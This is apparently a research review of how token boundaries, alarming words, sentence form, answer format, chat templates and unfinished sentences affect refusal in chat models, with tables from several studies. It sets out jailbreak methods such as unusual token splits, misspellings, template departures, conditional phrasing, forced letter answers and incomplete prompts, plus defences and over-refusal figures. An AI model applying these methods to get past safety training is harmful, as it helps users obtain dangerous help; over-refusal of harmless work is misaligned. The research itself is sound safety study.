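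Steering showed that the later part of the mechanism, which turns a refusal signal into a refusal, still worked. The researchers took 80 requests that had produced unsafe replies and added a refusal direction from the last prompt token onwards. The model then refused 78.7 per cent of them, whereas a random direction of the same length produced no refusals. The refusal direction also made the model refuse 55 per cent of harmless requests, so the result doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm.

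The researchers changed token boundaries only in the request and kept the closing template tokens the same. The signal at the last template token still became much weaker, so it must depend on how the model processes the request's tokens. This fits the view that the template mostly relays the signal.

### Training a model to ignore the boundaries

Wolf and colleagues then trained models to behave in the same way however the prompt was split. This consistency training uses no new refusals. It teaches the model to reproduce, on an unusual split, what the original model does with the usual one. For each prompt the researchers drew eight random splits, which on average had 3.6 times as many tokens as the usual one. Let $d_0$ be the gap between the two models on the usual split, and $d_{(1)}$ and $d_{(2)}$ the two largest gaps among the eight. The loss is

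$$L=\tfrac{1}{3}\left(d_0+d_{(1)}+d_{(2)}\right)$$

One version measures the gap in the models' word predictions over a whole reply, and the other measures it in the hidden states at the last prompt token. The table gives both versions' results for attack success under the search, over-refusal on XSTest, and instruction following on a standard test.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Safe XSTest requests refused | Instruction following |
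|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | none | 40.0% | 6.5% | 68.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | match predictions | 2.0% | 6.8% | 63.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | match hidden states | 3.8% | 6.4% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 32.0% | 6.2% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | match predictions | 0.5% | 16.3% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | match hidden states | 1.5% | 14.1% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | none | 38.5% | 6.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | match predictions | 9.5% | 5.2% | 50.3% |
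| Gemma 3 4B | match hidden states | 4.0% | 2.9% | 29.0% |

The training made refusal in OLMo-2 far less sensitive to token boundaries and barely increased over-refusal, but it more than doubled over-refusal in Llama 3.2. In the last row, 29 per cent of the model's answers to the safe requests were degenerate text, such as a single repeated word, so the low figure there isn't a benefit. Both smaller models also became much worse at following instructions.

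The choice of training prompts mattered as much as the boundaries. When the researchers trained OLMo-2 on harmless prompts alone, attack success fell only to 31.5 per cent. This training removed about three quarters of the distance between a harmful request's final-layer states under usual and unusual splits, but the harm probe still detected only a third of the attacked requests. Two states can be close overall and still differ in the direction that matters for refusal. After training on harmful prompts alone, the model refused 46.5 per cent of ordinary harmless instructions.

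The version that matches hidden states compares them only at the last template token, and this was enough to restore refusal. But the training can adjust weights throughout the network to produce the right state there, so this result doesn't show that refusal starts at that token.

### Misspellings, stray characters and template errors

Training on token boundaries also protected OLMo-2 against misspellings, which change the text as well as its tokens. Before this training, eight random character substitutions in each harmful request raised the model's rate of unsafe replies from 0 to 19.5 per cent. After consistency training that included harmful prompts, the rate was at most 1 per cent. Wolf and colleagues draw on earlier work for the idea that the model may process an unusual split much like a misspelled word. The result is some evidence that small changes to a request's characters can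 affect refusal, but the substitutions damaged words, so they don't show whether punctuation matters by itself.

Older studies found similar weaknesses in the chat template. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reported that a stray character after the end of the template sharply reduced refusals in most of the eight open models tested, but barely changed them in Llama 2 and Llama 3. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that departures from the expected template weakened refusal in a range of models, including Llama 3, and that retraining reduced the problem but considerably lowered performance. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones would fail.

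Template errors can also distort experiments. In the first version of their study, Wolf and colleagues had OLMo-2 generate its replies without the part of the template that opens the assistant's turn, and their search left out a newline. When they corrected the template and reran the attacks, the success rate on the untrained model fell from 56.5 to 40 per cent. They changed several things at once, so the newline's contribution is unknown.

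## How much do individual words and the form of the request explain?

When Hu and colleagues changed "identify" to "hack", the effect they measured next to that word could have come from the word itself or from its position. Harmful requests in test sets also tend to share vocabulary and sentence form. If models respond to those, a position can seem important only because a word that signals harm usually appears there.

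### Separating harm from alarming words

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, which is mainly about attacks on the start of the reply, includes a test that varies harm and wording separately. The test uses four groups of 120 requests. The harmful requests, with and without alarming words, come from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The harmless requests with alarming words come from XSTest, and those without come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B, including the average score of a harm probe at the last prompt token.

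| Request | Refused | Harm probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmful, plain words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, plain words | 8% | 0.04 |

The model evidently doesn't need the listed words to refuse a harmful request, but a refusal rate of 100 per cent can't show whether they add anything. Suppose a plain harmful request has refusal log-odds of 6, a probability of 99.75 per cent, and an alarming word adds 0.3. The probability rises to 99.82 per cent, and the expected number of requests answered out of 120 falls from 0.30 to 0.22. The refusal rate would probably be 100 per cent both with and without the word. If the model refused 59 per cent of the plain requests, the same increase of 0.3 would raise the refusal rate to 66 per cent.

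In the same test, SmolLM2 1.7B, a model that refuses less often, refused 66 per cent of the harmful requests with alarming words and 59 per cent of those without. The difference could be due to chance, because with 120 requests per group its margin of error is about 12 points. The test also sorts existing requests by their vocabulary instead of removing words from them, so the requests in the two groups may also differ in what they ask for.

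Among harmless requests, the gap between 59 and 8 per cent in Qwen reflects both the effect of words and the difference between two datasets. People wrote the XSTest requests to resemble harmful ones, and the paper treats 59 per cent as an upper bound on the effect of vocabulary. SmolLM2 refused only 12 per cent of these requests, far fewer than the plain harmful ones, so harm matters more than the listed words in that model too. The paper reports regression weights for harm and wording of 5.12 against 2.20 in Qwen and 2.83 against 0.55 in SmolLM2. The Qwen weight for harm means little, because when a model refuses every harmful request, the best-fitting weight is infinite and the reported number depends on how the software limits it.

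The test also led to the retraction of a claim in an earlier version of the analysis that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The claim was based on a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction on XSTest. The low value came largely from harmless requests that the model refused because of their alarming words, so the "refusal" direction partly represented vocabulary. A low cosine alone is therefore weak evidence for two separate concepts. Zhao and colleagues found a similar cosine in Llama 2, but their test with the question about harm doesn't depend on it.

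Probes can also pick up vocabulary and phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the state at the last token. The probes sorted familiar kinds of requests with more than 98 per cent accuracy, and simple classifiers that count words and short phrases did nearly as well. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content of the requests with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these as harmless. In a follow-up on two of the datasets, rephrasing the harmless versions raised accuracy from 21–37 per cent to 83–100 per cent.

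These probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 12 per cent for the probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. That probe's rate rose to 64 per cent when its training data included a second source of harmful requests. What a probe detects therefore depends heavily on its training examples, and a probe that works well at a certain position may be detecting the sentence's phrasing.

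### Scoring a whole vocabulary

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how far individual words push a model towards refusal. To find a suitable direction, they appended 24 harm words to 96 prompts and compared each with a neutral word of similar length. For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, the difference between the two hidden states just before the reply is

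$$D_{pw}=h_{pw}^{\text{harm}}-h_{pw}^{\text{neutral}}=\mu+A_p+B_w+I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the part common to all prompts and words, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ on the word, and $I_{pw}$ on the combination. In Qwen3.5 4B, $\mu$ accounted for 30 per cent of the squared length of the differences and $B_w$ for 15 per cent, so different harm words move the state partly in the same direction.

Arditi and colleagues steered at every position, but Zhang and colleagues steered only at the last two prompt tokens. Across eight models, subtracting 1.5 times $\mu$ there undid between 41 and 92 per cent of the extra refusals caused by an added harm word. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 4B, nearly all of the effect came from the last token. At the harm word's own position, the difference between the states mostly reflected which word it was and barely predicted refusal (a correlation of about 0.2,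 compared with 0.65 at the end of the prompt). This fits the view that information about a harmful word becomes a refusal signal only later in the prompt, though these correlations don't show whether either state causes refusal.

They then used the direction to score 71,583 words. Each word went at the end of 48 harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, and its score was the average movement along the direction:

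$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{1}{48\,\sigma}\sum_{p}\big[h(p+w)-h(p)\big]\cdot\hat{\mu}$$

where $\sigma$ is the normal spread of prompts along the direction. The highest scores went to sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile, but only at the 70th when the researchers used ordinary prompts that the model answered. The two rankings had a correlation of just 0.32, so a score describes a word in a certain kind of request, not the word alone.

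Zhang and colleagues next replaced words in complete requests. In harmless requests, they replaced the highest-scoring word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. As a control, they replaced the word whose score was closest to zero. In harmful requests, they found the word to replace by deleting each word in turn and measuring the movement along the direction. The table gives the results for the Qwen3.5 models, with the last three columns in percentage points.

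| Model size | Harmless requests refused before the change | Fall in refusal, high-scoring word replaced | Fall in refusal, control word replaced | Fall in refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 33% | 14.5 | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| 2B | 63% | 24.6 | 1.8 | 19.5 |
| 4B | 93% | 27.8 | 3.7 | 11.4 |
| 9B | 94% | 23.2 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 27B | 90% | 28.7 | 5.0 | 7.6 |

The larger models may seem more sensitive to words in harmless requests because they refused far more of these requests to begin with. As a share of its original refusals, the smallest model lost 44 per cent and the largest 32 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests fell less in the larger models, which may partly be another ceiling effect. By a different measure of refusal, the 4B model refused 98.6 per cent of the harmful test set before any change.

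Many replacements also changed what the request asked for, which is a bigger problem. Two independent language models judged whether each edited request still meant the same thing. They accepted only 33 and 53 per cent of the replacements of high-scoring words in harmless requests, and far more of the control edits. The replacements that both judges accepted still lowered refusal by 5 to 20 points for harmless requests across the eight models, and by 1 to 10 points for harmful ones. Individual words therefore affect refusal, but changes in meaning probably explain part of the effect in the table.

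Zhang and colleagues also traced where the shift arises in Qwen3.5 4B. MLPs contributed 73 per cent of it, nearly all from layer 18 of 32 onwards, which resembles the early recognition and late refusal that Weng and colleagues described. Direct attention to the harm word contributed only 1 per cent. Information from the word could still have moved to other positions early on, because three quarters of this model's layers replace ordinary attention with another mechanism that can also do this.

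### How safety training creates cues

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models learn refusal cues from the harmless parts of harmful training requests. One example is a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may also learn to associate "create a video" and "Can you help me" with refusing.

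To test whether models respond to cues other than the harmful content, researchers removed that content from the training requests and gave the model what was left. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6 per cent of these remnants. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them, but this is weak evidence for specific cues because the training included no requests that the model should answer. When the training also included ordinary harmless instructions, the model still refused 71.4 per cent of the remnants.

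| Version of the harmless remnant | Refused before safety training | Refused after training with harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Free rewrite with fewer elements | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Refusal rates barely changed when only the wording changed, but fell when parts of the content were removed. The model seems to have learned to refuse certain topics and situations more than certain phrases, although the experiment doesn't test "Can you help me" separately. Some of the over-refusal was unrelated to these cues. In another comparison by Xue and colleagues, safety training with the same kind of harmless examples made Llama 3 refuse 96 per cent of school maths problems. When they replaced those examples with 248 built from the remnants, the figure fell to 1 per cent, but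 more of the harmful requests succeeded.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the link to single words more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests with replies that explained the danger. They used the same 256 requests in each version of the training data, but added a stock refusal sentence only to the replies for the roughly 51 requests that contained one chosen word. They tested each model on 50 harmless requests per word.

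| Word in the harmless request | Answered, no stock sentence | Answered, stock sentence tied to another word | Answered, stock sentence tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 80–86% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 80–86% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 64–70% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88–90% | 72% |

When training tied the stock sentence to a word, the model answered fewer harmless requests containing that word. For "money", most of the drop occurred no matter which word the sentence was tied to, and the remaining 6 points amount to three requests. The effects for "shoot", "steal" and "drug" are larger and more specific to the word. Because only the replies differed, this is good evidence that training can turn a single word into a cue for refusal.

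Even a stock opening that wasn't a refusal made the model answer fewer harmless requests. When every safety reply in the training data began with "Thank you for asking!", the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 71 to 44 per cent, compared with 39 per cent when the replies began with a refusal sentence. The base-model study by Wang and colleagues similarly found that changing only the punctuation and spacing in a reply's opening could turn it into a cue for compliance.

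### Commands, questions and conditionals

Sentence form can act as a cue too. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that models associate grammatical patterns with subject areas, sometimes strongly enough to override meaning, and that these associations also affect refusal.

*Mood Matters* compares eight sentence forms. It starts with 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, each of which a language model rewrote in seven other forms. All 16 chat models tested were least reliable at refusing harmful requests phrased as conditionals. With ten attempts per request, the share of requests that got harmful help was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for conditionals than for commands. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B with one reply per request.

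| Form of the request | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 100% | 25% |
| Statement | 98% | 30% |
| Passive question | 90% | 8% |
| Question in the present tense | 89% | 16% |
| Question in the future tense | 88% | 16% |
| Question in the past tense | 83% | 17% |
| Noun phrase in place of the verb | 79% | 13% |
| Conditional | 76% | 8% |

The model refused both harmful and harmless requests most often when they were phrased as commands or statements, which suggests that these forms make refusal more likely whatever the content. But the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests slightly better when they were passive questions, with a gap of 82 points between the two refusal rates, compared with 75 for commands. The rewriting also changed more than grammar. The rewriting instructions specified hypothetical conditionals and abstract noun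 phrases, so some versions may have asked for something slightly different from the original.

A probe trained to detect harm in commands worked about equally well on all eight forms. But its accuracy was only about 70 per cent, so the harm signal could weaken considerably in some forms without the probe showing it. The probe also used the average of the model's states over all tokens, so it can't show where in the request the signal is.

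To find out how sentence form affects Gemma internally, the researchers used the method of Lee and colleagues to find early features that strengthen the refusal direction. They kept those that were more active in commands than in conditionals, and chose one in layer 5 that responds to imperative verbs and other expressions of command. Adding this feature at every prompt token made Gemma refuse all 97 harmful requests that it had answered in the other seven forms, and 49 to 66 per cent of the harmless requests it had answered, depending on the form. With the feature suppressed, Gemma answered 23 per cent of harmful commands, but gave harmful help for only 8 per cent.

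Three random features, added at the same strength, caused refusals in 18 per cent of the harmful cases. This shows that the main effect doesn't come only from disturbing the model. However, the comparison favours the chosen feature, because the researchers selected it as likely to increase refusal and set its strength to maximise that effect. A stronger control would use features unrelated to grammar that were equally likely to increase refusal.

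Phrasing a request as a command doesn't trigger refusal by itself. Three models refused at most 1 per cent of 60 everyday commands. They refused 10 to 35 per cent of the harmless commands in the main test, which sound more like harmful ones. The phrasing seems to matter when there is already some sign of harm.

The dependence on commands probably comes from training. In the post-training data for three open model families, 59 to 87 per cent of prompts ended in a command. The researchers also trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B separately on two sets of safety examples. When all the examples were commands, the model gave harmful help at least once in ten attempts for 85 per cent of harmful conditionals. When the examples took mixed forms, that rate was only 8 per cent, although the rate for commands rose from 0 to 23 per cent. The improvement for conditionals may be somewhat inflated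 because the same language model rewrote both the training examples and the test requests.

### When the reply has to be a letter

The expected form of the answer also affects refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions about hazardous knowledge in open and multiple-choice formats. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they often refused in open form. To compare how the models processed the two formats, the researchers converted the state at each layer into a word prediction.

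| Process | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer letter becomes likely (multiple choice) | layers 15–18 | layers 22–25 |
| The first word of a refusal becomes likely (open question) | layers 11–25 | layers 16–35 |

In the open format, the refusal word became more likely gradually across layers, while in the multiple-choice format the answer letter became likely within a few layers. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the layer 11 state at the end-of-turn marker had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the cosine was less than 0.04, close to the value for harmless requests. The same template token therefore carried a much weaker refusal signal in the multiple-choice format. In Qwen, the difference was too small and noisy to conclude much.

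If choosing a letter competes with refusing, disabling the attention heads that favour the letters should bring refusal back. In Llama, disabling ten of these heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of the refusal word from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling such heads in Qwen had little effect. Competition between these heads and refusal therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

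The main cause was the instruction about the answer format, not the list of options. The instruction had the same effect in the user's message as in the separate system message that precedes it. In both cases it came before the question, so one-way attention let it influence how the model processed every word of the question. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the instruction comes after the question.

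### Moving the same word

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues inserted a harm word at the start, middle or end of 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5 4B often answered. Refusal rose by 32, 18 and 30 percentage points respectively. When they compared all eight models on 130 prompts, the middle position had the smallest effect in every model. The average rise was 20 points at the start, 12 in the middle and 30 at the end.

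The word's position makes a difference here, but so does its role, which changes with position. In the middle it interrupts a sentence, while at the end it can look like an additional topic. In a related test with harmless prompts, 98.6 per cent of the refusals treated the appended word as part of the request. A word at the end is also the last token of the request, right before the closing template. The researchers compared these prompts with the unmodified ones, so the figures don't show how much a neutral word in the same place would have changed refusal.

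A test of position therefore needs to compare a harmful word with a neutral one at each position, keeping the sentence form and answer format the same. The model's initial refusal rate should be well away from 0 and 100 per cent, and any probe or direction should be derived from harmful and harmless requests with similar wording. Hu and colleagues' pairs keep the sentence almost identical but don't move the harmful word within it. Their results show that the next token has a strong effect, but not how much of that effect would remain if "hack" were moved elsewhere in the sentence.

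## Why do models sometimes refuse only after finishing a sentence?

In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) found that text added after a harmful request pushed small chat models towards compliance mainly while the first sentence of the added text was unfinished. When that sentence ended, the models moved part of the way back towards refusal. The popular claim about full stops comes from this paper. Both researchers work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, and in August 2025 news sites credited the claim to the company's research group, Unit 42.

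The sentence boundary was therefore inside the added text, not at the end of the user's question or in the model's reply. Press reports blurred this. Slashdot's summary puts the full stop in the user's prompt. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Research discovers a method to circumvent AI censorship* quotes Unit 42 as saying that each full stop "in the prompt" invokes the security filters again. The paper has a similar sentence about punctuation, but without those three words. The added text is part of the prompt, but most readers would take the phrase to mean punctuation in the request itself, which Li and Liu didn't test. Unit 42's own announcement, *Logit-Gap Steering*, doesn't mention full stops.

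### What happened at the full stop

Li and Liu explain the pattern through rewards. During training, a reward model scores a chat model's replies, and developers adjust the chat model so that its scores rise. Li and Liu had no access to the reward models behind Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so they used a stand-in:

$$\Delta r(h,t)=\ell(h,t)-\ell(h_{\text{neutral}},t)$$

Here $\ell(h,t)$ is the chat model's raw score for token $t$ when its hidden state is $h$, and $h_{\text{neutral}}$ is the model's hidden state after a friendly greeting. Across 50 harmful prompts, this measure was lower at sentence boundaries than inside clauses, by 4.9 units in Llama 3.2 1B and 9.5 units in Qwen2.5 0.5B.

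Ordinary grammar could produce the same drop. The token "of" might score 20 after "a cup" and 5 after the greeting, a difference of 15. "The" might score 14 at the start of a new sentence and 12 after the greeting, a difference of only 2. The measure would then fall at every full stop, even in a text about tea.

To rule this out, Li and Liu repeated the comparison with two separate reward models, one trained for safety and one for general quality:

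| Measure | Median at sentence boundaries | Median inside clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in from the chat model | +15.97 | +21.13 |
| Change in the safety model's score | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Change in the general model's score | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Only the safety model showed the same drop as the stand-in, and the paper concludes that the pattern comes from safety training. But a finished harmful statement may be easier to recognise as harmful than half of one. A reward model that gives finished harmful statements lower scores would show this drop even if the chat model processed full stops like any other token.

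The paper's claim that punctuation re-invokes "safety filters" is also misleading. Li and Liu cite OpenAI's InstructGPT research for the idea that reward models re-evaluate safety at sentence boundaries, but the reward model in that research gives a single score to a whole reply. A reward model is also used during training and doesn't run inside the chat model when somebody uses it.

The paper's more direct evidence is the gap between the model's scores for refusal words and for words of agreement, tracked through the added text. The gap shrank inside sentences and could widen again when a sentence ended. The paper shows this for one example text on each of three small models, and it doesn't compare the same text with and without its full stop.

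Billy Hewlett, who directs AI research at Palo Alto Networks, offered a simpler explanation that doesn't require a filter at the full stop. In remarks quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore, he said that models learn to continue text coherently, and that safety training often takes effect at natural stopping points, which an unfinished sentence lacks.

### A refusal that began with "However"

Five months earlier, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) had described a similar mechanism. In one case study, the request hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model, solved the puzzle, wrote one sentence that partly complied, and then refused in a second sentence that began with "However". The researchers used attribution graphs to study this behavior. These graphs trace how interpretable features inside the model contribute to a particular output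 word.

The model refused late partly because it was slow to recognise what it was being asked. It assembled the weapon's name letter by letter, and features for requests to make such a weapon became strongly active only after it had restated the request in its reply. When the researchers activated one of these features earlier, on the weapon's name, the model could refuse immediately. Activating features that respond to the weapon in general was much less effective and raised the probability of an immediate refusal to at most 6 per cent.

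Even after restating the request, the model usually carried on. At the end of the opening clause, the probability of starting a refusal was about 5 per cent. One word later, about 30 per cent of completions still avoided giving specific instructions. But once the model had begun a list, it almost always continued to the next comma or full stop. So a refusal could begin in the middle of a sentence, but this became much less likely as the sentence went on.

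The graph for "However" showed two groups of features working together, one for harmful requests and one for the start of a new sentence. The researchers then set the "new sentence" features to zero, with two different results:

| "New sentence" features | Attention | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | normal | refused, starting with "However" |
| set to zero | held fixed | mostly refused directly, without "However" |
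| set to zero | free to change | continued to comply |

With attention held fixed, the features mainly affect the wording of the refusal. When attention can change, switching them off also changes what information the model takes from the earlier text, and the refusal disappears. The features therefore seem to enable refusal mainly through attention. The graphs miss this step because they don't trace how attention patterns form, as the researchers acknowledge. This result also comes from one prompt in one model, and a comparison with unrelated features is needed to rule out that a general disturbance removed the refusal.

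### Competition between refusing and continuing

The Transformer Circuits Thread study suggests that the model was ready to refuse but was "waiting for the opportunity" of a new sentence. A simple competition between possible next words would look the same. If $r$ is the score for starting a refusal and $c$ the score for continuing the current text, the probability of refusing at the next token is

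$$P(\text{refuse})=\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{c}}$$

Suppose the refusal signal $r$ is 2 throughout the reply, while $c$ is 7 inside a sentence and 1 at its end. The probability of refusing is then 0.7 per cent at each token inside the sentence and 73 per cent at the full stop. If 20 tokens precede the full stop, about 13 per cent of replies turn into refusals before it and another 64 per cent at it. About five times as many refusals therefore begin at the full stop as inside the sentence, even though $r$ stays the same.

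The intervention on the "new sentence" features doesn't show whether the signal changes in the real model. At a new sentence, attention could bring in more information about harm or stop bringing in the unfinished list. Either change would make a refusal more likely.

The tendency to continue a sentence can also favour refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a differently disguised request that the same model refused. When the researchers changed the request to ask how to detect the weapon instead of how to make it, the model still refused, and wrongly described the request as being about creating weapons. Having begun a sentence about what it does not provide, it completed the sentence by naming something it would normally refuse to provide. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the sentence correctly mentioned detection instead. Anthropic presents these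 follow-up results as preliminary.

### Requests that stop in the middle of a sentence

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tested the effect of unfinished sentences on a larger scale. They compared complete harmful questions with versions in which a comma replaced the question mark and one of nine kinds of short cue invited the model to continue the sentence. The main experiments used five chat models (Gemma 3 4B and 27B, Qwen3 4B and 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B) and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

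The paper describes 210 questions, with 30 for each of six types, but six types would give only 180. Its appendix counts seven types, and *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2025), an earlier workshop version of the study, lists all seven by name, so the total of 210 is correct and "six" is a mistake.

Another language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the replies. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and recorded where any refusal began. Kim and colleagues counted every score above 0 as a harmful reply, although their instructions to the judge describe scores up to 0.2 as "no harmful content". A stricter threshold lowers the rates but leaves most of the difference:

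| Score needed to count as harmful | Complete questions | Unfinished questions |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 26.4% | 38.4% |
| above 0.2 | 22.5% | 35.6% |
| above 0.5 | 13.8% | 25.0% |
| above 0.8 | 9.2% | 17.5% |

Human judges also rated replies to unfinished questions as harmful more often than replies to complete ones. For the Llama chat model and one kind of cue, the rates were 47.1 and 24.8 per cent. The judge model overstated both rates, at 63.3 and 32.9 per cent, but found the same pattern.

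Kim and colleagues measured how late a refusal came by counting the tokens the model wrote before its first refusal phrase, a measure called the refusal distance. They treat those earlier tokens as harmful. The model wrote more harmful text before refusing when the prompt's question was unfinished than when it was complete, and more still when the prompt discouraged the model from ending its sentence. Most refusals appeared after the model had finished the sentence that the prompt began. Kim and colleagues chart this share but don't give a number.

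The table shows results on a related pattern from the 2025 workshop version, for unfinished questions with one kind of cue. The last column is the share of replies with harmful content that then turned into refusals.

| Model | Harmful, no refusal | Harmful, then a refusal | Share followed by a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 4% | 26% | 87% |
| Qwen3 4B, chat | 12% | 30% | 71% |
| EXAONE 3.5 2.4B, chat | 32% | 21% | 40% |
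| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 41% | 26% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 70% | 3% | 4% |

Both Llama versions often continued the harmful sentence, but only the chat version often refused afterwards. Chat training evidently gave the model a tendency to refuse, which an unfinished sentence could delay but not remove.

The effect of the sentence ending itself is harder to determine. Phrases such as "I'm sorry" normally begin a sentence, so a judge that detects refusals by these phrases will find most of them after a sentence boundary. The rest of a reply is also usually longer than its first sentence, so there are more places for a refusal to occur after that sentence. A better measure would compare the chance of a refusal starting at each boundary with the chance at each token inside a sentence.

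The workshop version also makes the stronger claim that a refusal cannot begin until the harmful sentence is complete. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mid-sentence refusals are a counterexample, though they come from a different model.

### Was the missing question mark responsible?

The unfinished questions in Kim and colleagues' study lack a question mark and also contain a cue to continue. All nine kinds of cue follow a comma instead of a question mark, yet two of them led to fewer harmful replies than complete questions did. So the missing mark alone can't explain the results, and what the cue prompts the model to write matters a great deal. The workshop version also charts results for questions that end in just a comma, but its table of rates leaves them out. These questions come closer to isolating the effect of punctuation, though even a comma suggests that more text will follow.

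A second problem is the chat template, because leaving out even its closing tokens can weaken refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues compared prompts with and without the template in two models:

| Model | Chat template | Harmful replies, complete questions | Harmful replies, unfinished questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 32.9% | 57.9% | 25.0 |
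| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 16.7% | 18.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | no | 24.3% | 32.6% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | yes | 42.4% | 65.5% | 23.1 |

The main experiments probably left the template out. The figure for complete questions in the comparison with human judges, 32.9 per cent, is the same as in the Llama row without a template. Also, in one of the paper's examples, Qwen3 32B responds to a complete question by continuing in the user's voice, as a model might without markers showing whose turn it is.

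The effect in Llama almost disappears with the template. The remaining difference of 1.5 points could be due to chance, since the margin of error for 210 complete questions is about 5 points at this rate. The end-of-turn marker may give Llama the stopping point that the unfinished sentence lacks. In Qwen, however, the difference is larger with the template than without it. Kim and colleagues are therefore right that the template doesn't always remove the effect, but the results for Llama without a template are weak evidence of how Llama behaves in an ordinary chat.

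It is also surprising that Qwen gave more harmful replies to complete questions with the template, because developers train chat models with it. Qwen may have given fewer harmful replies without the template because it often continued the question instead of answering it.

Kim and colleagues also tested two older commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, through OpenAI's interface. GPT-4o's average harmfulness score was below 0.05 for every kind of cue. Kim and colleagues give no scores for complete questions, so this test doesn't show whether leaving the sentence unfinished affected the scores.

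### Training the model to refuse sooner

If continuation competes with refusal, training a model to refuse more strongly might not make it refuse any earlier. The workshop version found this pattern when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows how each version replied to unfinished questions with the same cue as before:

| Training | Harmful, no refusal | Harmful, then a refusal |
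|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 26% |
| Refusals of complete requests | 1% | 42% |
| Refusals of unfinished requests | 1% | 0% |

After training on complete requests, the model still began with harmful text in 43 per cent of cases, but almost always refused later. It learned to refuse straight away only when trained on unfinished requests. This shows that a model can interrupt a sentence to refuse if its training includes examples of doing so.

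In the 2026 version, Kim and colleagues tested more kinds of cue and found that this ability didn't transfer well. They trained Llama on unfinished requests with three endings, one of them just a comma. Harmful replies and the refusal distance fell clearly for one of the trained cues but hardly changed for the other. Among the kinds of cue left out of training, results improved much for only one and got worse for several. The model improved more on complete questions than on unfinished ones, even though it was trained only on unfinished ones.

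The model seems to have learned to recognise distinctive phrases instead of harmful continuations in general. The format may also have contributed. The training examples labelled the instruction and the response, so if the test prompts lacked these labels, the model had to apply what it had learned to an unfamiliar layout.

The same approach made Qwen3 4B refuse sooner, but more of its replies were harmful and its text quality declined. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in style, because Qwen tends to reinterpret a harmful request safely instead of refusing it outright.

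### Strengthening the neurons that end a sentence

Kim and colleagues also tried to change when the model ends its sentence by acting on individual neurons, the units inside its MLP layers. They selected termination neurons, whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.25 with the positions of sentence-ending marks, and multiplied that activity by a factor $\alpha$:

$$h_{l,n}\leftarrow \alpha\,h_{l,n}$$

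Here $h_{l,n}$ is the activity of neuron $n$ in layer $l$. The experiments used factors of 0.25, 2 and 4 on Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. With a factor of 2, the models more often refused immediately and gave fewer harmful replies. With a factor of 4, refusals fell again and the models wrote unrelated text.

The result for the factor of 2 fits the idea that ending the sentence lets the model refuse. But Kim and colleagues describe the increase relative to the factor of 0.25, which weakens the neurons, so some of the difference may come from fewer refusals in that condition. The neurons could also affect refusal directly, because a neuron that is active near full stops may do several things, and a correlation doesn't show which one matters here.

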